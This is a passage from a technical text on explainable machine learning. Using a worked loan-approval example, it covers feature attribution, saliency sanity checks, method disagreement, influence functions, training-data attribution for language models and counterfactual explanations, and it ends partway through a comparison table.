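Removing inputs requires at least one run of the model per input, which is slow for a large photograph. Computing a network's gradient takes only one forward and one backward pass, however many inputs there are. A saliency map shows the gradient of an image classifier as a picture, with the strongest colours where a tiny change to a pixel would affect the output most. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle in these maps by averaging the gradients for many copies of the image with random noise added.

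The refused applicant's gradient is 1 for income and −2 for debt. These are rates, so they don't divide up the score. A common variant multiplies each rate by its input, which gives 38 for income and −24 for debt. These add up to 14, the score without the further deduction.

Gradients can also miss an input that clearly matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0. Their solution, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and adds up the gradients along the way:

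$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The results add up to the difference between the two outputs, a property called completeness, as long as the function has no jumps. The loan model has a jump. Its gradient is 1 for income and −2 for debt on both sides of the jump, so the formula gives −12 and −14 and misses the 10-point deduction. Standard networks don't have this problem, and the loan model can avoid it if we change it slightly so that the deduction builds up steeply but continuously as income falls just below 40 and debt rises just above 10. On the line from the baseline to the applicant, debt passes 10 while income is still above 41. The deduction starts only when income reaches 40, so all 10 points go to income. The attributions become −22 for income and −14 for debt, which add up to −36.

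Shapley values split those 10 points equally. Sundararajan and colleagues describe the same contrast with the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller value, while Shapley values split it equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$. The researchers call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

Integrated gradients have a uniqueness theorem too. Completeness is one of four axioms that only methods based on such paths always satisfy, and the straight line is the only single path that treats interchangeable inputs alike. The other three axioms are:

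- Dummy: an input that never affects the output gets zero.
- Linearity: attributions for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sums of their attributions. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) notes that this suits ensembles, in which several models vote.
- Implementation invariance: two models with the same outputs for all inputs get the same attributions.

According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), SHAP and SmoothGrad also satisfy implementation invariance. This is a sensible requirement for dividing up an output, but it means these attributions can't reveal a model's mechanism. The loan formula and the equivalent network with a hidden unit, for example, must receive the same attributions.

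### Eight methods as local approximations

These methods come from different fields, but Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, proved that eight of them do essentially the same thing. Each fits a linear model $g$ to the complex model $f$ around an input $x_0$:

$$g^* = \underset{g}{\arg\min}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\;\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

The methods differ in the neighbourhood $\mathcal{Z}$, from which they draw the changes $\xi$ to the input, and in the loss $\ell$, which measures the mismatch between the two models. Some compare outputs, and others compare gradients. (C-LIME, in the table, is a version of LIME that adds noise to the inputs instead of switching them off.)

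| Method | Changes to the input | What the linear model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Vanishingly small noise | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | Larger noise | Gradients |
| C-LIME | Larger noise | Outputs |
| Gradient × input | Scale all inputs down very slightly | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | Scale all inputs down by any amount, as far as zero | Gradients |
| Occlusion | Switch off one input at a time | Outputs |
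| LIME | Switch off sets of inputs, with more weight on small changes | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Switch off sets of inputs, with Shapley weights | Outputs |

This is why attributions belong with surrogates. A list of attributions is a proxy relation that, like any surrogate, holds within a certain range. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju also proved a "no free lunch" theorem. However accurate such an explanation is in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error that any model of the same simple type could achieve over all inputs. This minimum can be large when the model being explained is very non-linear. Nobody can therefore say which method is best without specifying the neighbourhood.

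The theorem doesn't apply when the complex model is itself linear. In that case, for numerical inputs, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the model's weights, while the other five methods return each weight multiplied by its input. An applicant can use the weight on income to see how much another thousand of income would add to the output, and the product to see how much their present income adds compared with an income of zero.

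Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju checked their results on World Health Organization life expectancy data and home equity loan applications. In one experiment, they altered the inputs that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction changed. The five methods in the second group did best when those inputs were set to zero, but the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when noise was added instead. Which method performs best may therefore depend on the test a researcher chooses.

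The result does not cover some well-known methods, including Grad-CAM, which combines the activations of a late layer in an image network, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while calculating the gradient.

### Does the map depend on what the model learned?

Guided backpropagation produces unusually crisp pictures. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that this crispness can be misleading. They replaced the parameters of Inception v3, a network trained to classify photographs, with random numbers in 17 steps, starting at the output end. At each step they compared the new maps with the originals. They also tested smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and clothing.

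The maps from the gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially, as they should. The maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed, even when all the network's layers were random. Integrated gradients and gradient × input were in between. In their maps, a bird's outline remained visible after many layers had been randomized, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled, so the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately.

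In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the digit and clothing images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Integrated gradients still showed the shape of the digit, partly because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values. The black background has a value of zero, so only the digit can appear in the map. Some maps also looked very much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no trained model.

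Later papers questioned how much the first test can show. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task. When images contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient both passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) came closer to the original result, finding that every method that leaves the gradient calculation unmodified was sensitive to randomisation.

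Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two more basic problems. First, maps pass the test by changing, and pure noise changes every time. Binder and colleagues proved that uninformative random maps get nearly ideal scores on a common measure of image similarity. Gradients are often noisy, which may have helped gradient maps pass. Second, randomising the last layers leaves the earlier ones intact. If the early layers don't respond to a lake in the background, no later layer can, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. When they randomised a layer in one network with connections that bypass layers, the outputs remained clearly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map shouldn't have changed completely.

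They also found that guided backpropagation was much better than the gradient and integrated gradients at identifying regions that change the output when blurred. Its maps therefore probably contain some information about the model. This doesn't show that the method is reliable, though, because the two tests measure different things and neither establishes faithfulness on its own.

Recent papers treat the randomisation check as one piece of evidence and show how much its result depends on the way similarity is measured. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a medical image classifier that produces its own explanation maps. After full randomisation, the maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals, which suggests that they fail the check, but the top tenth of image patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), the researchers randomised a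 network's last three layers and compared one method's maps from before and after. The rank correlation was about 1.00, while a measure of visual structure fell to around 0.5. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains models of the Earth's weather, randomised all the weights at once and, as a control, also compared the random models' maps with one another. The random models' integrated-gradients maps resembled one another more than they resembled the trained model's maps.

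### When methods disagree

The methods covered so far give the refused applicant quite different explanations. The table uses the baseline with income 50 and debt 5 for methods that need one, and the continuous version of the loan model for integrated gradients.

| Method | Income | Debt | Larger in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −2 | Debt |
| Gradient × input | 38 | −24 | Income |
| Removing one input | −22 | −24 | Debt |
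| Integrated gradients | −22 | −14 | Income |
| Shapley values | −17 | −19 | Debt |

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said they often ran into disagreements between explanation methods. The interviewees looked at which features came top, in what order and with what sign, and cared little about the exact numbers.

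Krishna and colleagues then compared six of the eight methods in Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju's table (all except C-LIME and Occlusion) on four data sets. Disagreement was worse for text than for tables of data. In a network that sorted news sentences by topic, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position for fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. Agreement looked better on the COMPAS data, partly because the data have only seven features, so any two lists of the top five must share at least three. For photographs, the result depended on the size of the regions being scored. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, whereas integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

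On the COMPAS and credit data, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The local-approximation result predicts this, because the first pair estimates weights and the second estimates weights multiplied by inputs. Much of the disagreement therefore arises because the methods estimate different quantities, and doesn't show that any of them is wrong.

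People who use the methods don't seem to resolve disagreements this way. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. About a third of the reasons they gave for preferring one explanation concerned the method's theory or how recent it was. Another third were that the explanation matched their intuition, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. Of the 14 who had encountered such disagreements at work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving them, and two suggested measuring fidelity.

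*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that attribution methods agree more. This goes beyond post-hoc explanation because it changes the model. Two methods can also agree and both be misleading. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, so they offer a ten-item checklist for reporting choices such as the baseline and how inputs are removed. They also note that people can deliberately make attributions misleading.

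Attributions can also disagree between models, because equally accurate models may rely on different inputs when two inputs are strongly correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, in this case, no ranking of inputs can be faithful to each model, stable across models, and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair. A lender that retrains its model every year could therefore give the same applicant a different main reason each time, without any error in the attribution method. The theorem matters less to someone who only wants to explain the current model, because they can give up stability.

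### Attribution for language models

A language model's inputs are tokens, the words or pieces of words that make up a prompt. A 300-token prompt has about $10^{90}$ subsets, too many to compute exact Shapley values. Researchers can instead sample subsets or score larger units, as Chlenski and colleagues did when they removed whole sentences. It's also unclear what a neutral baseline would be. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest replacing the numbers that represent each word with zeros, but no real prompt would give the model that input.

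Attributions that give each token one number also have to divide the effects of combinations of tokens. Shapley values split the effect of a phrase such as "not good" between its words, just as they split the loan model's deduction between income and debt. A surrogate like those in *SPEX* can instead give the combined effect its own term. For the loan applicant, the terms would be −12 for income, −14 for debt and −10 for having both, which reproduce all four scores exactly.

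### What the impossibility theorems rule out

An applicant who sees −17 next to "income" will probably conclude that earning more would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this kind of inference can be no better than guessing. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and integrated gradients. (Their version of linearity requires that when a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own function.)

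Two invented models compute a score from income alone. In model A, the score rises by 1 point per thousand at every income. In model B, it falls by 1 point per thousand between 36 and 40 thousand, then rises by 1.4 points per thousand from 40 to 50 thousand. With a baseline of 50 thousand, the applicant's income of 38 thousand lowers the score by 12 points in both models, so every complete method gives income the same attribution, −12. But a slightly higher income would raise the applicant's score under model A and lower it under model B.

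Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs always exist if the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for reasonably large neural networks, and if the baseline includes cases outside the neighbourhood of interest. Someone can fix the model's behaviour near the applicant, choose any attribution they like, and then adjust the model further away until it produces that number. Suppose a user wants to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart, such as rising and falling. For any rule that uses only the attribution, the success rates it can guarantee for the two kinds satisfy

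$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip achieves 50% on each, and no rule can guarantee a better combination.

SHAP's numbers still divide the gap as promised, so the theorem doesn't show that they are wrong. It concerns guarantees that hold for every model in the class, so users may still guess well on some real models. It doesn't cover the plain gradient, which reliably detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes, and it doesn't apply if the user knows that the model is linear.

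Results close to the worst case also occur in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets and used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images, where each feature was a single pixel. Testing single pixels is demanding, because people usually read a saliency map by region.

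Researchers have also made this mistake when studying cancer trials. In one study cited by Bilodeau and colleagues, they concluded from near-zero Shapley values that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. A near-zero value alone doesn't justify that conclusion, because positive and negative effects can cancel out.

They propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. For a model whose output can't change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to check ten features for sensitivity to small changes, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. The loan applicant needs only six. Raising the income by one thousand at a time gives scores of 5, 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20, so the applicant learns that an income of 44 thousand is enough for approval, which can't be learned from any of the attributions.

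## What can past cases tell us about a decision?

A loan officer can explain a refusal by pointing to an earlier applicant in nearly the same position, without dividing up the score. The refused applicant has an income of 38 and a debt of 12. If the lender also refused someone with an income of 37 and a debt of 13, that earlier case is the obvious precedent.

Case-based reasoning turns this habit into a method. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) gives its standard cycle, taken from Aamodt and Plaza: retrieve the past cases most like the new one, reuse their solution, revise it where the new case differs, and retain the result for next time. The retrieved case both supplies the answer and justifies it, much as a precedent does in court. If the lender decided applications this way, citing the case would be a faithful explanation, because the decision would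 have come from it. But the loan model computes a score from a formula without looking up past cases, so a precedent for its decision is a post-hoc explanation, and someone has to show how the precedent relates to the model.

### Finding neighbours for a model

The simplest way to link a decision to past cases is by distance. A nearest-neighbour search measures how far the new input is from every training case and returns the closest ones. The refusal at income 37 and debt 13 is a straight-line distance of 1.4 from the applicant, while the refusal at income 36 and debt 11 is 2.2 away. But the calculation doesn't use the model, so the search would return the same precedent for a different model trained on the same cases, even one that approved the applicant.

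In 1999, Caruana and colleagues proposed comparing activations instead. The distance between two cases $x$ and $x'$ is then

$$d(x, x') = \big\lVert f^{[\ell]}(x) - f^{[\ell]}(x') \big\rVert$$

where $f^{[\ell]}$ gives the activations in layer $\ell$. Their network predicted deaths from pneumonia, and two patients counted as similar if they produced similar activations, whatever their records looked like. How much this helps depends on the layer. The loan model's only hidden unit switches on for the applicant and also for someone with income 20 and debt 30, who scores −50, so by this measure the distance between them is zero. Larger layers make finer distinctions, but Poché and colleagues report that it's still unclear which way of measuring similarity is best.

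Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, describe another approach, the twin system, which pairs a network with a separate case-based reasoner that works on the same data. The network makes the prediction, and the reasoner retrieves cases to explain it. To connect the two, researchers extract feature weights from the network and use them in the reasoner's distance calculation. If a network predicts the price of a house, for example, its twin can present similar houses and their prices, with similarity based mostly on the features the network weights most heavily.

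There are several ways to get the weights. To weight a feature, Shin and colleagues set it to zero in every training case and averaged the size of the resulting changes in output, which gives one set of weights for all cases. In the mid-2000s, Nugent and Cunningham used the coefficients of a local linear surrogate, which they built with much the same method as LIME, introduced about a decade later. A more recent method, COLE, calculates attributions for every case and looks for cases with similar attributions.

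Changing the weights can change which past case serves as the precedent. Suppose the lender also refused someone with income 40 and debt 12, who scored 16. With equal weights, this person is 2 away from the applicant, so the refusal at 37 and 13 is still the nearest. If debt counts double, as it does in the model's gradient, the refusal at 37 and 13 is 2.2 away, and the one at 40 and 12 becomes the nearest.

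The refusal at 40 and 12 is also the better argument. The person with income 37 and debt 13 earned less and owed more than the applicant, so that refusal is a weak reason for refusing the applicant too. The person with income 40 and debt 12 earned more, owed the same, and still didn't get a loan. Lawyers call this an *a fortiori* argument. Nugent and colleagues selected cases on this principle, preferring one close to the decision boundary to the nearest neighbour. (Counterfactuals lie just across that boundary.)

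Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 search results and found only 21 distinct twin systems. Fewer than five of the papers they examined had adequately tested whether the cases helped users. Twin systems also inherit the problems of feature attribution. For example, if the feature weights depend on an arbitrary baseline, so does the choice of which past case to retrieve.

### Similar, typical and influential cases

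In one of Keane and Kenny's illustrations, a network classifies a handwritten 6 as a 0. Its twin retrieves training images that look like sixes but are labelled 0. The search shows only that these images resemble the new one. They may well have caused the mistake, but to find out we would need to test their influence, that is, whether the network would have classified the 6 correctly without them.

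The training case most similar to a prediction may not be the one that affects it most. For example, a model with three training cases, with the values 2, 4 and 9, might always predict their mean, which is 5. The case most similar to the prediction is 4, but removing it and retraining changes the prediction by only 0.5, while removing the 9 changes it by 2.

| Case removed | New prediction | Change |
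|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5 | +1.5 |
| 4 | 5.5 | +0.5 |
| 9 | 3 | −2 |

So the case nearest the prediction is the least influential, and the furthest is the most influential.

The 4 is also the most typical case, meaning its total distance from the other two is the smallest. Researchers call such cases prototypes. According to Poché and colleagues, most methods select prototypes without using the model, so they describe a data set or a class rather than explain a decision. Prototypes can also make the data look tidier than they are. Some methods therefore add "criticisms", cases that the prototypes represent badly, like the 9 here. MMD-critic, a 2016 method by Been Kim and colleagues, first chooses prototypes whose distribution matches the data's as closely as possible, then looks for cases where the two distributions differ most. The lender's typical refusals might be people with low incomes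 and moderate debts. A good criticism would be someone with income 75 and debt 30, who scores 15 and is refused despite earning far more than the others.

Anyone with the loan model and a file of past applications can look for neighbours and prototypes. Measuring influence also requires information about how the model was trained on past cases, which the loan formula alone doesn't contain.

### Influence functions

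Removing each training case in turn and retraining would settle the matter, but it's far too slow for a large model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from the statistics of the 1970s and 1980s. Let $L(z, \theta)$ be the loss, a measure of how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on case $z$. Training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over all $n$ cases. If case $z$ now counts for slightly more, by an amount $\epsilon$, the best parameters shift at the rate

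$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Here $\nabla_\theta L$ is a gradient with respect to the model's parameters, not its inputs, and it shows which changes to the parameters would affect the loss on $z$ most. $H$, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the average loss, and it measures how quickly the fit to the whole training set gets worse as the parameters move away from $\hat\theta$. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ therefore gives a larger shift in directions where the other cases offer little resistance. One more gradient translates the shift into a change in the loss on a test case:

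$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Removing $z$ is the same as changing its weight by $-1/n$, so the predicted change in the test loss is $-\mathcal{I}/n$.

For the model that predicts the mean, the loss can be half the squared error, which makes $H$ equal to 1. The gradient for the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, so the formula predicts that removing it will shift the prediction by −4/3, or about −1.3. The true shift is −2. The formula's estimates for the 2 and the 4 are +1 and +0.3, which are also two-thirds of the true values. The formula ranks the cases correctly but underestimates the shifts, because it is an approximation for small changes and each case here is a third of the data. With 1,000 cases, the same estimate would be 99.9% of the true value.

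Koh and Liang compared the formula's predictions with the results of actual retraining. The two matched closely for a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits, and had a correlation of 0.86 for a small image network that hadn't finished training. They also found that, in a classifier that separates ones from sevens, some training images of sevens made the model less likely to recognise another seven. A search for similar images would miss this, because it doesn't account for how the cases combine in training.

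They then found that different training images had influenced two models that both correctly classified the same picture of a fish. Both models had learned to tell dogs from fish. One was a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. The images that influenced it most had pixels similar to the picture's, and among these, fish mostly helped and dogs mostly hurt. The other was the Inception v3 network with only its last layer retrained. Pixel similarity mattered much less for this model, and some of the most helpful training images were dogs.

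Influence can also help find faults in the data. Koh and Liang trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict which would return to hospital within 30 days. The data originally included 24 children, three of whom had returned. The researchers deleted 20 of the children who hadn't, so that three of the remaining four had returned. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. Its weights didn't reveal the cause, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one for being a child. But for a misclassified child, the four children in the training data were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next case, which identified them as the source of the errors. In another experiment, the researchers gave 10% of a set of emails the wrong spam label. Checking the most influential emails first found the errors faster than checking at random or starting with those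 with the highest loss.

### Are the estimates right?

The formula assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Neither is usually true of a deep network. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested how much this matters, starting with networks small enough to calculate $H$ exactly. On a classic data set of flower measurements, the rank correlation between estimated and actual influence was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also reduced it sharply. The correlation also varied between test cases, so the method may work for one decision and fail for another by the same model.

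Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that the estimates are fairly accurate answers to a different question. They split the mismatch with retraining into five parts, and three of these account for most of it:

- Retraining from scratch can end at a quite different set of parameters, whereas the formula describes a shift from the present ones.
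- Researchers add a damping term to make $H$ invertible, and it also keeps the parameters close to where they are.
- Most networks stop training early, so retraining without a case also includes the effect of extra training on all the other cases.

The other two parts, errors from the straight-line approximation and from solving the equations inexactly, were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

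Bae and colleagues then wrote down the question that the formula does answer. In the notation of *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), adjusted here for a single removed case, it asks which parameters minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, f_{\theta_0}(x_i)\big) \;-\; \epsilon\, L(z, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2$$

The first term penalises changes to the present model's outputs, measured by $D$, and the last penalises changes to its parameters $\theta_0$. The middle term rewards doing worse on $z$. Together, the terms describe how the model would change if it had to forget this case but otherwise stay as it is.

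This reply has changed how researchers judge the estimates. *Groups Don't Move as One* measures accuracy against Bae and colleagues' target instead of against retraining, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted the same reformulation for much larger models. The reformulation suits someone looking for mislabelled emails, who wants to know which cases strongly affect the present model. It is less helpful to a patient who asks whether the prediction would have been different if the hospital had never used a certain record, because that question is about retraining.

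The method in *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) comes much closer to answering it. Training involves random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the cases, so the same data can produce different models, and no method can predict that variation from the data. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore fix all the random choices and ask how this particular model would have differed if the data had been different. They calculate the influence exactly, by differentiating backwards through every step of training, instead of approximating it from the finished model. When they removed a random 1% of the images from a small image classifier's training set, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For a language model with two billion parameters, fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods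 did no better than guessing.

So the fragility that Basu and colleagues found seems to come largely from the approximations. However, MAGIC needs a training procedure in which small changes to the data have smooth effects, and many standard procedures must be modified first. Each test also removed many cases at once, so the correlations show that the summed influences are accurate but are weaker evidence about any single case.

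The main obstacle is the amount of computation, because MAGIC needs a backward pass through the whole training run for each prediction. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of passes by combining predictions. A single pass can give the influences for any weighted sum of predictions, so a few well-chosen sums can approximate the influences for many predictions. The paper's two methods did better than the available alternatives on an image classifier and on a language model with 92 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

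### From one fact to 160 billion tokens

For language models, this research is called training-data attribution. It is difficult because there is so much training text. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched all 365 million passages (160 billion tokens) used to train their model with eight billion parameters. Their method, TrackStar, computes a gradient for each passage, corrects it with an approximation of $H$, and compresses it to about 65,000 numbers. It then ranks passages by how closely their gradients point in the same direction as the gradient for the model's answer. Scaling all gradients to the same length was essential, because otherwise long, irrelevant passages often ranked highest.

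Researchers tested TrackStar with 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located, and compared it with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query. BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, with at least one in its top ten for 85% of the facts, compared with 52% for TrackStar. But TrackStar's passages had more effect on the model. One extra training step on a passage from its top ten raised the probability of the correct answer by 2.1 percentage points on average, compared with 0.8 for BM25.

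Passages can affect an answer without stating it. When the model correctly completed a sentence saying that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, TrackStar's top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have guessed the city from the name. Other results were noise, such as a gaming podcast for a question about where Cadillac was founded. Chang and colleagues found that influential passages were more likely to state the fact as models got larger and trained for longer.

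The extra training step is a practical test, but it measures what a passage would add now. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) stress in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that this may differ from what the passage contributed originally. A passage that taught the model a fact early on may have little effect once the model knows it. Chang and colleagues suspect that this is why they found fewer influential passages stating very common facts.

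In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) adjust a model to make text it generated more likely, then less likely, and see which training texts are most affected. They report better results than earlier methods on measures of influence.

These methods don't agree well with one another. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 of them on seven fine-tuned language models with up to eight billion parameters. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, separate models that measure similarity of meaning, or overlapping words. Rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with those based on similarity of meaning. Even on the easier task of using one method's scores to predict which of two documents another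 method would rank higher, accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods used the same kind of information. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make, much as a lender could choose a convenient baseline for Shapley values.

### A matching document is not a cause

The most direct way to connect an output with the training data is to look for the same words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the OLMo models, whose training data are public. It finds the longest stretches of a reply that appear word for word in the 4.6 trillion tokens of training data, keeps those with the most unusual wording, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds per reply because the system looks phrases up in an alphabetical index of the data. For example, when a model wrote that the Space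 Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, a user could open web pages from the training data containing those words.

Liu and colleagues warn that users shouldn't interpret the documents as causes of the output, or even as evidence for it. A common phrase may appear in thousands of documents, and the model might have written it without any particular one of them. The absence of a match doesn't prove much either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts the match, and for excerpts longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method at ranking the true source highly.

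Finding texts that support a model's output is easy to confuse with finding the training data that shaped it, even in research. *TRAK* (2023) describes fact tracing as finding the training examples that cause a model to produce a fact, but the benchmark it uses scores methods on finding texts that express the fact. By that measure BM25 beats TrackStar, although the passages BM25 finds have less effect on the model. Matlin and colleagues call the first aim *corroborative* attribution and the second *contributive* attribution. A journalist checking a claim needs corroborative attribution, while a developer who wants to know why the model made the claim needs contributive attribution.

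Even a good influence score only predicts what would happen if the training data changed, so the best way to test it is to change the data. Matlin and colleagues describe a study by Coalson and colleagues, who traced toxic output in a small language model to its training documents. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of them reduced it by 33%, but the model also became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores were partly informative, but they mixed toxic passages with common function words and stray tokens in harmless text. When the researchers scored individual tokens instead and suppressed the worst clusters during training, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten.

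### What is the example an example of?

Suppose the lender finds the right case and tells the applicant, "We also refused someone with an income of 37 and a debt of 13." The applicant still has to work out which part of the case matters. It might be that both incomes are below 40, that both debts are above 10, or that the two people live in the same town. In a simpler example from Poché and colleagues, two objects are both red and round, and a person may assume that their colour makes them similar when the model relies on their shape.

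Mann (2024), in *Understanding via exemplification in XAI*, argues that this is a general weakness of explaining with examples. Mann draws on Catherine Elgin's theory of exemplification, in which an example refers to only some of its own features. A paint company's colour card, for instance, is an example of a shade, but not of a size or shape. Mann compares learning to recognise a bird from a photograph with learning from a field guide illustration. The photograph may show an untypical bird surrounded by other species, while the illustration shows a typical one, makes its distinctive features prominent and leaves out the rest. Mann calls the first kind of example a sample and the second an exemplar, and finds that most methods for explaining image classifiers produce samples.

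Readers can misinterpret a sample by picking out the wrong feature, or by picking out the right one but misjudging how widely it applies. Someone who correctly sees that a picture of a robin illustrates a red breast still doesn't know whether the model relies on that feature for all robins, most or only a few. Adding information can help with both problems. For example, the lender could tell the applicant, "You and this person both had an income below 40 and a debt above 10, and the model takes off 10 points for that combination." A well-chosen contrast, such as a robin next to a red-breasted flycatcher, can also help with both.

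This makes the precedent much clearer, but most of the explanation now comes from the sentence rather than the case. It also requires the lender to know already which features the model uses. That's easy with the loan formula, but with a deep network, those features are what people wanted the example to reveal. Mann accepts that no manageable set of examples could show everything such a network relies on. Choosing a good exemplar therefore depends on another faithful explanation, perhaps a feature attribution, and any mistake in that explanation will carry over to the example.

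Researchers can calculate which features make past cases influential, as Koh and Liang did in their hospital experiment. The four influential patients shared many features with the misclassified child, so a reader who saw only their records might have picked the wrong one as the explanation. Koh and Liang calculated how the influence would change if they altered each feature of those four patients. The feature that recorded whether a patient was a child accounted for a significant part of the influence.

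## What does a counterfactual explain?

A counterfactual explanation shows a refused applicant what would have led to an approval. In this case, the model would have approved the loan if the debt had been 9. An earlier refusal, however well chosen, doesn't show this. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* to help people affected by automated decisions understand a decision, contest it, and see what they could change to get a better result. They argued that none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic.

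### The closest input with the wanted output

Training holds the cases fixed and adjusts the model's parameters. Wachter and colleagues do the reverse, holding the parameters fixed and adjusting the input until the model gives the wanted output:

$$\underset{x'}{\arg\min}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the counterfactual, $y'$ the desired output and $d$ a measure of distance. The first term penalises outputs far from $y'$, the second penalises counterfactuals far from $x$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. In practice, the search starts with a low $\lambda$ and raises it until the output is close enough to $y'$.

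For the refused applicant, $y'$ is 20. If $d$ is the sum of the sizes of the changes and $\lambda$ is 1, the best candidate has a debt of 9.125 and scores 19.75, so it would still be refused. Raising $\lambda$ to 10 brings the score to 19.975. As $\lambda$ grows further, the debt approaches 9 and the score approaches 20.

The choice of distance has a large effect on the result. The table compares four cases that the loan model approves.

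| Case | Income | Debt | Sum of changes | Straight-line distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less debt only | 38 | 9 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 20 |
| Some of each | 39.2 | 9.6 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 20 |
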